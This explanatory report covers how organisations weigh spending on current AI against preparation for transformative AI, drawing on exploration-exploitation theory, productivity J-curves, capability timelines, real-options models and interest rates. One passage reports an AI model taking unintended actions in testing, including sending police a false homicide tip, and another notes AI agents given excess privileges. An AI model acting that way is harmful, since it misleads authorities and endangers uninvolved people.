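# How organisations divide resources between using today's AI and preparing for transformative AI

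## What is being divided, and between what

Organisations that use or build artificial intelligence (AI) divide their resources between two broad purposes, near-term use and preparation for transformative AI. Near-term use means spending to get value from AI systems that exist now, such as a bank's customer-service assistant or a hospital's transcription software. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Managers can usually see within a few budget cycles whether near-term use was worth the money. The value of preparation depends on when much more capable systems arrive and what they turn out to need, and well-informed people disagree about both.

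The choice depends on the kind of organisation. A retailer buys its AI from others, so it decides how much to buy and how to prepare for later versions. A government also has to consider people who neither buy nor sell AI. An AI developer, a company that trains its own models, can prepare by building the more capable systems itself, which retailers and governments mostly cannot do.

### Four scarce resources

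The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. It takes a different form for each of the four resources being divided: money, computing power, skilled staff and managers' attention.

Money is the clearest example. If an insurer spends $2 million this year on licences for an AI assistant, it cannot spend that money on converting twenty years of claims records into a format that any later system could read. It could borrow to spend more, but the total would still be limited.

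Compute is the computing capacity developers use to build and run AI models. In a given hour, a chip can either run a finished model to answer users' requests (inference) or run experiments and train new models (research compute). A developer can move chips between these two uses, for instance at night when fewer customers are awake. It can't quickly increase the total, because new capacity needs a building and a power supply as well as chips.

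AI has moved the shortage of skilled staff more than it has ended it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, carries an Ars Technica report from October on a study of coding agents, AI systems that write software largely on their own. The agents produced more code, but people still had to review it, which offset the gain, and the amount of finished software did not rise. Engineers who are reviewing that code have less time to work out how the company will test next year's models.

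Management attention is the hardest resource to buy with money. A board that meets for three hours a month has limited time for discussion, and adding directors does not give it more. An organisation can also devote much of its attention to the future without spending any money on it. Forrester's *The Real AI Bottleneck Is Organizational Reinvention, Not Computing Power*, advice from a business research firm, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) distracts managers and gives them an excuse to wait. This is plausible, though Forrester supports it with company anecdotes and does not measure the attention lost.

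The textbook rule is to divide a resource so that the last unit brings the same expected benefit in every use. If the benefits differ, moving a unit from the weaker use to the stronger one increases the total. Nobody can compute this division for transformative AI, but the rule explains why putting everything on one side is rarely right. The thousandth licence for an AI assistant does less good than the first licence, and the same is true of hours spent on scenario planning.

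### Three kinds of preparation

"Preparing for AI" can refer to very different activities. One is readiness, which is work that lets an organisation use later, more capable systems well. An insurer might assemble two thousand settled claims with the correct decision noted on each. When a new model comes out, staff can test it on the file and learn within a day whether it beats the one they have. The file stays useful whichever company makes the model. Readiness also includes work habits. Forrester gives the example of Westpac, an Australian bank that runs an "AI Shark Tank" programme to recognise teams that use AI inventively.

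Frontier development means preparing for transformative AI by building more capable systems oneself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its own AI in the research that leads to new models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much this has sped up the company.

Protection is preparation that reduces the harm later systems could do, through safety research, security, oversight and contingency plans. In October 2026, according to a report in The Verge cited by AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic described unintended actions Claude had taken, including a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The company said it was cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. This takes engineers' time and probably makes the tests less realistic. The isolation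 fixes a present fault, and it matters more as the models being tested become more capable.

A figure for spending on "AI preparation" is almost meaningless without these distinctions. One company may have put $50 million into training a stronger model, and another the same sum into security against stronger models. If the first investment works, it brings transformative AI closer and increases the need for the second. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect extremely capable AI soon and conclude that developers should pause or greatly slow frontier development, because companies are not on track to make such systems safe. They want much less work on building stronger models and much more on making them safe. Forrester advises firms to ignore AGI timelines through 2027 while they build up their capacity to reorganise work. This amounts to advice in favour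 of readiness, although Forrester would say it was arguing against preparing for AGI.

Some expenses serve two purposes. A developer that runs its chips for paying customers loses research hours today, but the revenue can fund research later. To use invented prices, if an hour of inference earns $4.50 after other costs and renting a chip for an hour costs $3, each hour of serving customers pays for an hour and a half of research. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. Conversely, a revenue shortfall leaves less for both research and products unless investors make up the gap. AI Forecast Ledger records a TechCrunch report that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is running $20 billion below earlier projections.

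Users of AI have the same overlap on a smaller scale. The insurer's file of settled claims helps it choose a model this year, and a pilot (a limited trial run to learn something without committing to full deployment) may earn a little money while staff learn. To classify a mixed expense, one can ask whether the organisation would still pay for it if it served only one of the two purposes. If so, the other purpose adds almost no cost, and counting the whole sum as preparation overstates what the organisation has given up.

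### Why organisations favour what they know

This tension predates AI, and the standard account of it is *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) by James March, an American scholar of organisations. Exploitation means refining and applying what an organisation already knows how to do. Exploration means searching for and experimenting with what it does not yet know. Both draw on the same resources. An organisation that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits becomes very good at something that may stop being worth doing.

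March argued that organisations drift towards exploitation without anyone choosing it. The returns from exploitation are more certain, come sooner and occur closer to the people who did the work. Practice then improves the familiar method, so managers have good reason, on the evidence they have at the time, to choose it again. The unfamiliar method never gets the practice that might have made it competitive.

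His paper includes a simulation of an organisation with a code of beliefs about the outside world. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code is updated from the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. When members adopt the code quickly, everybody soon agrees, and the differences that could have improved it disappear. The organisation ends up with more accurate beliefs when members learn more slowly. Because the model is deliberately simple, the result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. It is still relevant to a company that moves its whole staff onto one standard way of using an AI assistant within a few months.

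Near-term use is mostly exploitation, and preparation is mostly exploration. But a firm's first pilot with today's AI is exploration, even if the goal is savings this year. Similarly, when a developer trains a larger model using a method it trusts, the work is closer to exploitation, even though the product is still in the future.

### Costs that come before the returns

The benefits of using today's AI are also delayed. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes this delay for general purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI, which spread through many industries and need other changes before they deliver benefits. Firms must redesign processes, retrain people and reorganise data. These investments are intangible, and national accounts mostly omit them.

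In an invented example, a firm of ten people produces $1 million of output a year. One year, one of them does nothing but rebuild records and procedures for a new system, and output falls to $900,000 for the same hours of work. Measured productivity falls by a tenth, although the firm has also produced new records and procedures that its accounts leave out. The next year all ten do ordinary work and, with the new procedures, produce $1.15 million. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, and part of that rise is the return on the earlier, unmeasured investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

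In the general case the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

*s*<sub>U</sub> × *g*<sub>U</sub> − *s*<sub>I</sub> × *g*<sub>I</sub>

Here *g*<sub>U</sub> is the growth of the stock of intangible capital, and *g*<sub>I</sub> is the growth of new investment in it. The shares *s*<sub>U</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> are the income from that stock and the value of that investment, each divided by measured output. Early on, investment grows fast from almost nothing, so the second term dominates and statistics understate growth. Later, when the stock is large and investment levels off, they overstate it. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors corrected for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software, the level of United States productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

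For a manager, this makes March's drift worse, because spending on readiness is recorded as a cost with no matching output. Firms can also use the J-curve to excuse poor results. A firm that bought licences and changed nothing else has not made the investment that would lead to later gains, but its first-year accounts may look just like those of a firm that is rebuilding its processes. Rapid progress in AI adds another risk, because a firm may spend two years building procedures around weaknesses that a later system does not have.

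### Timelines at the end of 2026

How serious that hazard is depends on timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks, and that it has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend held, a company that signed an eighteen-month contract to install an AI system would finish the contract when models could handle tasks about 32 times as long as at the start.

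METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than a tenth in every variant, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error that large shifts a date by only about four months. The work that the tasks leave out matters more than this error. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models remain weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked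 automatically.

In their autumn forecasts, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

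Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they derive a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that by November had been less than 4 per cent. They projected forward in several ways, getting central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors.

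Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation of the public data. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later, in which case AI doing research would explain less of the acceleration.

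Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the shorter timelines but is more cautious about what follows them. He thinks a doubling of speed from added research labour, most of it AI, rules out the strongest version of the claim that compute holds everything back, but that compute could still become the limit later. Whether it does determines how much an extra chip is worth to a developer compared with an extra researcher.

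*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the forecasts on different grounds, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon extrapolated from METR's measure is 33 times what OpenAI found for the same models in real use, and 41 times what Google found. This serious gap is consistent with the weakness on tasks that are hard to check automatically. The figures are weak evidence about Anthropic, which has released no comparable data and whose progress prompted the new forecasts.

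The most developed alternative to the short timelines is the view of AI as "normal technology", which computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

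Narayanan explained why in a note that September. AI now writes nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they still need people, they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people keeping the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He can therefore accept nearly all the measured progress and still expect slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy.

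Surveys widen the range further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those answers predate three years of fast progress, but the gap between the two dates still shows how much time respondents allowed between a capability and its use.

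Such differences in forecasts can change how a firm divides its budget. Suppose a firm can put $1 million into present use and get back $1.3 million, or put it into readiness work that returns $4 million if far more capable systems arrive within three years and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, readiness work has the higher expected return if the chance of arrival is above 1.3 ÷ 4, or about 33 per cent. The AI Futures forecasts put the chance above that threshold, while a manager who trusts the 2023 survey would probably put it well below.

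Real readiness is less of a gamble than this. If Narayanan is right, cleaner data and better testing bring gradual benefits even without a sudden jump, though some of that work may come too late if the shortest timelines prove correct. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that events could entirely overtake much institutional preparation. The case for protection depends less on timing, since Narayanan also calls for investment in human understanding and control of AI, and regards a fully closed loop of self-improvement as the point where control could fail.

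Sarma and colleagues advise planners to agree in advance on observable signs that would make them revisit their assumptions. One of their examples is AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help. Models would go from 27-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, in about six months at METR's rate of doubling, though they would succeed only half the time.

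## Models of when a firm should commit to AI

A manager who has settled on a forecast for AI still has to decide when to spend money on it. Business schools teach a simple rule for this, net present value (NPV). The manager adds up the benefits a project should bring, discounts the later ones because money next year is worth less than money now, and subtracts the cost. If the result is positive, the firm invests. The rule compares investing today with never investing. But most firms could also invest later, which may be the best choice when a technology is improving quickly.

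### Why a profitable project can be worth postponing

NPV is misleading when a firm can delay an investment and its cost is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover the money once spent. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a widget factory that costs $800, opens at once and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today. The NPV is $300, so under the NPV rule the firm should build.

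If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has a half chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650, which is worth $386 in today's money. Waiting costs the firm $100 of sales in the first year. But it saves about $73 of interest on the $800, and if the price falls, the firm avoids building a factory worth $250 less than it cost. After discounting, a half chance of avoiding that loss is worth about $114. The net gain is roughly $86, the difference between $386 and the $300 from building now. This is the option value of waiting, the gain from being able to decide later, when the firm knows more. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefits of waiting and the firm should build immediately.

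The effect can be much larger when news keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let a project's value drift up and down continuously, like a share price, and let the firm invest whenever it likes. The firm does best to wait until the project's value reaches a fixed multiple of its cost:

multiple = *ε* / (*ε* − 1)

Here *ε* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*ε*² + (*α* − ½*σ*²)*ε* = *r*, where *α* is the expected yearly growth of the project's value, *σ*² is the variance of that growth and *r* is the discount rate. With no expected growth, a variance of 0.02 (a typical yearly swing of about 14 per cent) and a discount rate of 2 per cent, *ε* is 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The right to start the project later is worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost, even if the project would only break even today. If the project's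 value shrinks by 5 per cent a year, perhaps because rivals are moving in, the firm should wait only until the benefits are about 1.2 times the cost. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also finds that waiting for benefits of twice the cost can be best under reasonable assumptions.

Economists call this approach real-options theory because the right to invest resembles a financial option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) extended the theory to hiring and product development as well as capital equipment.

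The factory example involves uncertainty about prices, but a firm buying AI is often more uncertain about how good the next version will be. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) opens with a 1976 passage in which the economist Nathan Rosenberg argues that a firm expecting a better version of a technology soon may delay adopting the current one, for fear of committing itself to practices that will quickly go out of date. Such expectations may help explain why steam spread so slowly through shipping.

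Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, add learning as a reason to move early. In their model, a firm that adopts the current version of a technology learns to get more out of the next. Innovations arrive at unpredictable times and with unpredictable profits, and the old version stays on the market, perhaps at a discount. Depending on the conditions, a firm may buy every version, buy the current one and keep it, skip it and buy the next, or wait for the next to appear and then buy the old one. Two firms facing the same choice can both be right to decide differently if one has learned from an earlier purchase.

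### A model of deploying, piloting or waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) is a theoretical paper that applies these ideas to a company considering an AI system. The company can deploy the system now, run a pilot or wait. At a single later date, it sees how useful AI has become and decides whether to deploy the system if it hasn't already.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
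|---|---|---|
| *m*<sub>0</sub> | Usefulness of AI today | 1.0 |
| *M* | Usefulness of AI at the later date, unknown today | 1.8 on average |
| *k*<sub>0</sub> | The firm's present ability to use AI (data, skills, procedures) | 0.8 |
| *A* | Economic importance of the task | 1 |
| *I* | Sunk cost of full deployment | 2 |
| *δ* | Value today of one unit of money at the later date | 0.95 |
| *d* | Ability gained by deploying | 0.2 |
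| *ℓ* | Ability gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| *p* | Cost of the pilot | 0.12 |
| *ρ* | Upgrade capture | 0.2 or 0.8 |

Upgrade capture is the share of future improvement in AI that a system installed today can use without being rebuilt. It is low when the system's instructions, data connections and safeguards are tailored to one supplier's model, and high when engineers can swap in another model in an afternoon.

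In each period, a working system earns *A* × *k* × *m*, the importance of the task times the firm's ability times the usefulness of the AI. Because the terms multiply, a firm with disordered records gets little from an excellent model. Writing *μ* for the average of *M*, the value of deploying now is

*D* = *Ak*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub> − *I* + *δA*(*k*<sub>0</sub> + *d*)[*m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ*(*μ* − *m*<sub>0</sub>)]

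The values of piloting and of waiting are

*P* = −*p* + *δ* E[max(*A*(*k*<sub>0</sub> + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)]

*W* = *δ* E[max(*Ak*<sub>0</sub>*M* − *I*, 0)]

E is the average over the possible values of *M*. The "max" terms reflect the firm's option not to deploy. If deploying at the later date would lose money, the firm does nothing and gets zero.

A deployment with an upgrade capture of 0.2 makes a small loss. In the first period the firm earns 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 and pays 2, a loss of 1.2. By the later date the firm's ability has risen to 1.0. AI has improved by 0.8 on average, and the installed system gains a fifth of that, or 0.16, which raises its usefulness to 1.16. The second period's discounted earnings are therefore 0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16 = 1.102, and the total is 1.102 − 1.2 = −0.098. With an upgrade capture of 0.8, the system gains 0.64, the second period's discounted earnings are 0.95 ×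 1.0 × 1.64 = 1.558, and the total is 0.358.

A firm that waits still has an ability of 0.8 at the later date, so deploying is worthwhile only if AI's usefulness has reached 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. Tewari assumes the improvement follows a lognormal distribution, in which most outcomes are modest and a few are very large. In the example, the chance of exceeding 2.5 is about 5 per cent, and waiting is worth only 0.014. The pilot raises the firm's ability to 1.2, which lowers the break-even point to 1.67, and AI has a 57 per cent chance of reaching that level. After subtracting its cost of 0.12, the pilot is worth 0.117.

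With low capture, then, the firm should pilot, and with high capture it should deploy. Deploying beats the better of the other two choices when upgrade capture exceeds

*ρ*\* = (max(*P*, *W*) − *D*<sub>0</sub>) / [*δA*(*k*<sub>0</sub> + *d*)(*μ* − *m*<sub>0</sub>)]

where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the value of deploying a system that captures no improvement at all, here −0.25. The example gives (0.117 + 0.25) ÷ 0.76, or about 0.48. If a pilot were impossible, the threshold would drop to about 0.35, because deploying would only have to beat waiting.

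Tewari treats capture as free, while acknowledging that replaceable parts can make a system slower, more expensive and more complicated. In the example, deploying is worth 0.241 more than piloting at a capture of 0.8, so the firm could spend up to 12 per cent more on installation to reach that level before piloting became the better choice.

Running the pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it adds to the later decision, which is about 0.22 in the example. That value depends on what the firm still knows once the model it tested is obsolete. An insurer might use its pilot to learn which claims need human judgement and how to measure a wrong decision, and both lessons would apply to any later model. If its staff instead spent the pilot perfecting prompts for one model, *ℓ* might be close to zero, even with an impressive demonstration and hundreds of users.

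### Why faster progress can delay commitment

An improvement in expected future AI makes every choice more valuable, but by different amounts. A system installed today gains only the share it can capture. A firm that deploys later gets the whole improvement, provided it does deploy. These are the values from Tewari's formulas for three levels of expected progress:

| Average future usefulness (today = 1) | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, capture 0.2 | Deploy, capture 0.8 | Capture needed for deploying to win |
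|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | 0.054 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.73 |

Raising expected usefulness from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.609 to the value of a pilot but only 0.114 to that of a deployment with low capture. The deployment now makes money, so the NPV rule would approve it, but it has fallen further behind the pilot. As expected usefulness rises, the capture a deployment needs to match the pilot falls at first, because there is more improvement to absorb, and then rises as the pilot becomes more valuable. Above an expected usefulness of about 4.3, even a deployment that absorbs every improvement is worth less than the pilot on these settings.

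Greater uncertainty also raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot. If the spread parameter of the distribution doubles from 0.45 to 0.9 while the average stays at 1.8, the value of waiting rises from 0.014 to 0.101 and that of the pilot from 0.117 to 0.252. Firms that have not committed benefit from the better outcomes and can refuse to deploy in the worse ones. The value of deploying does not change, because it depends only on the average. In this model, the wide disagreement among forecasters about AI is a reason to keep options open, even for a manager whose own best guess is moderate. Tewari cites evidence that firms more exposed to generative AI cut investment after late 2022, which is consistent with firms keeping their options open.

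METR's time horizons can't be used directly in these formulas, because *M* measures what AI is worth to a firm for a particular task. Anyone who expects slow diffusion, as Narayanan does, would choose an average close to 1 however fast the horizons grow.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, an early deployer cannot replace its system. Real firms can, and with that option the value of deploying would also rise with uncertainty, because the firm would replace the system only if AI improved enough. In the example with a capture of 0.2, replacement at the full cost of 2 adds 0.8 × (*M* − 1), so it pays only if usefulness exceeds 3.5. The chance of that is roughly 0.3 per cent, so the option adds less than 0.001 to the value of deploying. With the wider spread of 0.9 it adds about 0.044, still far too little to change the ranking. In the original example, deployment would be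 worth as much as the pilot only if replacement cost little more than a fifth of the first installation.

The assumption about learning matters much more. Tewari sets learning at 0.4 for the pilot and 0.2 for full deployment, but accepts that deployment may teach more because staff meet real working conditions. If both are set to 0.2, the pilot is worth −0.045, which is worse than waiting. If both are 0.4, deploying with low capture is worth 0.122, slightly more than the pilot. The advice in the paper's title therefore depends on the model's assumption about how organisations learn. A pilot run by enthusiasts on last year's clean data might teach much less than the first month of ordinary use.

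The model also fixes the installation cost at 2 on both dates, but coding agents may well make it cheaper to connect a system to a firm's software. If the cost fell by a quarter by the later date, the pilot would be worth about 0.51, more than the 0.358 from deploying with high capture. However, retraining staff and agreeing who answers for mistakes may cost as much as before, even when the code is nearly free. The two-date structure favours early deployment, because an early system earns twice and a late one only once. A longer horizon would reduce that advantage.

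The model includes competition only as a fixed loss from delay. If waiting or piloting lost the firm 0.10 in customers, the capture threshold in the example would fall from 0.48 to about 0.35. The effect of rivals can be more complex. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes two firms that can invest in competing research projects. In one outcome, competition reduces the value of waiting and a firm invests early. In another, both firms delay longer than a single firm would.

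Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that Omega may hold investments affected by the paper's themes. Readers can check the algebra, but the parameter values were chosen to illustrate different outcomes and do not come from any firm's accounts. The ranking of choices is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a recommendation. A firm could ask what it would learn from a pilot that it would not learn from deployment, and how much of its installation it would have to pay for again.

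### When sellers take the gain from waiting

In Tewari's model, the installation cost is the same whenever the firm buys. But sellers may raise their prices once their product improves, and *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait* (Cabral and Dezső, 2006) shows that this can remove the reason to wait. In the paper's model, two sellers offer one buyer rival designs of a new technology. Each design may improve in any period, with the same probability and independently of the other. The buyer pays a single licence fee for one design and all its later versions, and cannot later switch to the other.

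In an invented example, the basic version of either design is worth $1 million a year to the buyer and the improved version $10 million. Each design has an even chance of improving in any year, and the buyer values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. Competition drives today's fee to zero, so buying now is worth about $83.6 million. If the buyer instead waits a year and only one design improves, its owner can charge the full difference between the two, leaving the buyer no better off than with the basic version. The buyer gains from waiting only if both designs improve, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas a buyer who had chosen a design at the start would need only that design to improve. Waiting is worth about $79 million.

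The buyer therefore adopts at once, even though waiting would be worth about $86.3 million to the buyer and sellers together. With a third seller, two improved designs are more likely to compete later, and even a single leader has to offer a better price because the buyer might wait for the others. In the same example, waiting is then worth about $83.8 million to the buyer, very slightly more than adopting at once.

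The result depends on sellers being unable to promise their future prices and on the buyer being tied to one design. A firm that signs an exclusive five-year agreement with one of two suitable suppliers is close to this situation. A firm that pays by use and has software that can work with several models is in a quite different position, because it can switch when another supplier pulls ahead. Cabral and Dezső also assume that the technology is already profitable to use, whereas Tewari's early deployer must first recover a large installation cost.

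### When a firm keeps the older system

A firm may also have reason to refuse a better system that is already on sale. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, April 2026) models firms with weak governance, meaning poor control over what their AI systems can access and do. To get value from a more capable system, such a firm connects it to more data and lets it take more actions, so an attacker who takes over the system can do more damage.

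The firm chooses how broadly to deploy AI, *b*, and how much to spend on security, *s*. Its profit is

(*c* + *q*)*b* − *b*²/2 − [*b* / (*b* + *s*)] × *λbc* − *s*

where *c* is the system's capability, *q* is the organisation's readiness to use it and *λ* is the severity of losses after a breach. The fraction *b*/(*b* + *s*) is the probability of a breach, and *λbc* is the damage. When *λc* is above 1, the firm buys some protection and its best breadth of deployment is *c* + *q* + 1 − 2√(*λc*). Otherwise it buys none, and its best breadth is *q* + *c*(1 − *λ*). In either case the profit is half the square of that breadth. If *λ* is above 1, greater capability reduces both deployment and profit until *c* reaches *λ*, and only then do they begin to recover.

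Choi sets *λ* from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach, with the global average equal to 1. That gives 1.25 for financial firms and 2 for healthcare. Suppose a bank with a readiness of 2 could replace a system of capability 0.5 with one of capability 2. Its profit would be 1.76 with the old system and 1.69 with the new one, so it would be better off keeping the old one. The same upgrade would reduce a hospital's profit from 1.13 to 0.50. A retailer, with a *λ* of 0.71, would gain from upgrading.

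The bank's refusal could easily be reversed, since it would upgrade if the new system had a capability of about 2.2. The hospital would need 4.5. Better controls that lowered the bank's *λ* from 1.25 to 1 would also lead it to upgrade, and its profit would rise from 1.76 to 2.36, before the cost of the controls. For a firm in this position, money spent on protection also makes near-term use more profitable.

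Choi's model assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that it does not show whether access grows with capability. If a firm limits each system to the data and actions its task requires, it has less reason, or none, to reject better AI. The model also leaves out rivals, who might push a firm to upgrade even when its controls are poor.

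### Pilots that never end

In Tewari's model, the firm can lose no more than the cost of the pilot because it stops if deployment would be unprofitable. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, warn that organisations often fail to stop. Spending in stages creates an option only if the firm would abandon the project after bad news. Without clear criteria for doing so, it may end up making a large investment in instalments.

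If the firm in the example always deploys after its pilot, however useful AI turns out to be, the pilot is worth −0.12 + 0.95 × (1.2 × 1.8 − 2), or 0.032, compared with 0.117 for a firm that can stop. The freedom to abandon the project therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the pilot's value. Greater uncertainty also no longer raises that value when the firm always deploys, because it takes the bad outcomes along with the good ones.

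Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why stopping a project is hard. A trial can show that a technology works in one setting, but a failed trial can't prove that it wouldn't work with more time, other customers or a different design. Closing a project is also routine for an executive who has twenty, but it may damage the project manager's career. Managers at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally recognised as needing to end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

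Managers of a struggling AI project have an unusually good excuse to continue, because a better model is always a few months away. The excuse is sometimes valid, since a pilot that failed in March on a task slightly beyond the models of the time might succeed in September. But the firm can find out without keeping the team together, by closing the pilot and saving the test cases for the next major model. A firm can observe how useful outside models are at little expense, just as the holder of a financial option can observe the share price. But the firm's own ability to use those models depends on what its staff do, so managers have no outside signal for when to give up.

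The remedy is to set the deadline, the permitted uses and the required results before the pilot begins. An insurer might give an AI claims assistant four months to match experienced staff on 95 per cent of two thousand old cases, with no more than a set number of serious errors. If the assistant misses the target, the project ends, even if someone has suggested a promising use for it in marketing.

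Strict rules for abandoning projects can make a firm throw away discoveries it never planned to make. For this reason, Adner and Levinthal (2004), replying to their critics in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, object to treating firms' difficulty in abandoning projects as a problem of poor implementation. They see a place for looser exploration, in which managers set aside a modest budget without approving each idea. A promising discovery must then win larger funding from senior managers, who can compare it with other uses of the money.

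## Models of an economy that expects transformative AI

A single firm deciding whether to wait takes the interest rate as given. If most people in a country expected transformative AI, they would change how much they save and borrow, which would change the rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But if they expect wealth to determine who controls AI labour, they have a reason to save as much as they can before transformative AI arrives.

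### Why expected growth and expected extinction both raise interest rates

Suppose a woman earns $100,000 this year and expects to earn $130,000 next year. An extra dollar will matter less to her next year than it does now, so she would rather borrow than save. If everyone feels the same way, lenders are scarce and can charge more. People who fear that humanity will not survive also have little use for savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that both expectations raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) in most standard models. In the simplest of them,

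1 + *r* = (1 + *g*)<sup>*η*</sup> / [*β*(1 − *p*)]

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth of consumption and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. *β* is the weight people give to next year's welfare, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they grow richer. With *β* at 0.99, *η* at 1 and ordinary growth of 1.8 per cent, *r* is about 2.8 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, would raise *r* to about 31 per cent. With ordinary growth, a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise *r* to 3.9 per cent.

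In a January 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or financial markets were badly wrong. Three years later, interest rates still did not reflect the fast growth that Silicon Valley expects, a puzzle Halperin discusses in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

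Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth as near certain, but poor evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in ten years and the economy then grows by 30 per cent a year. When a 30-year bond bought today pays out, people are more than 200 times richer than they are now, so the money is worth almost nothing to them. By the formula's logic, investors who were certain of this would demand interest of about 21 per cent a year. If they thought the chance was 50 per cent, they would demand only 5.2 per cent, because in half of all cases the payout would keep its usual value. A 10 per cent chance would add about a third of a percentage point, which is easy to miss among the other influences on interest rates.

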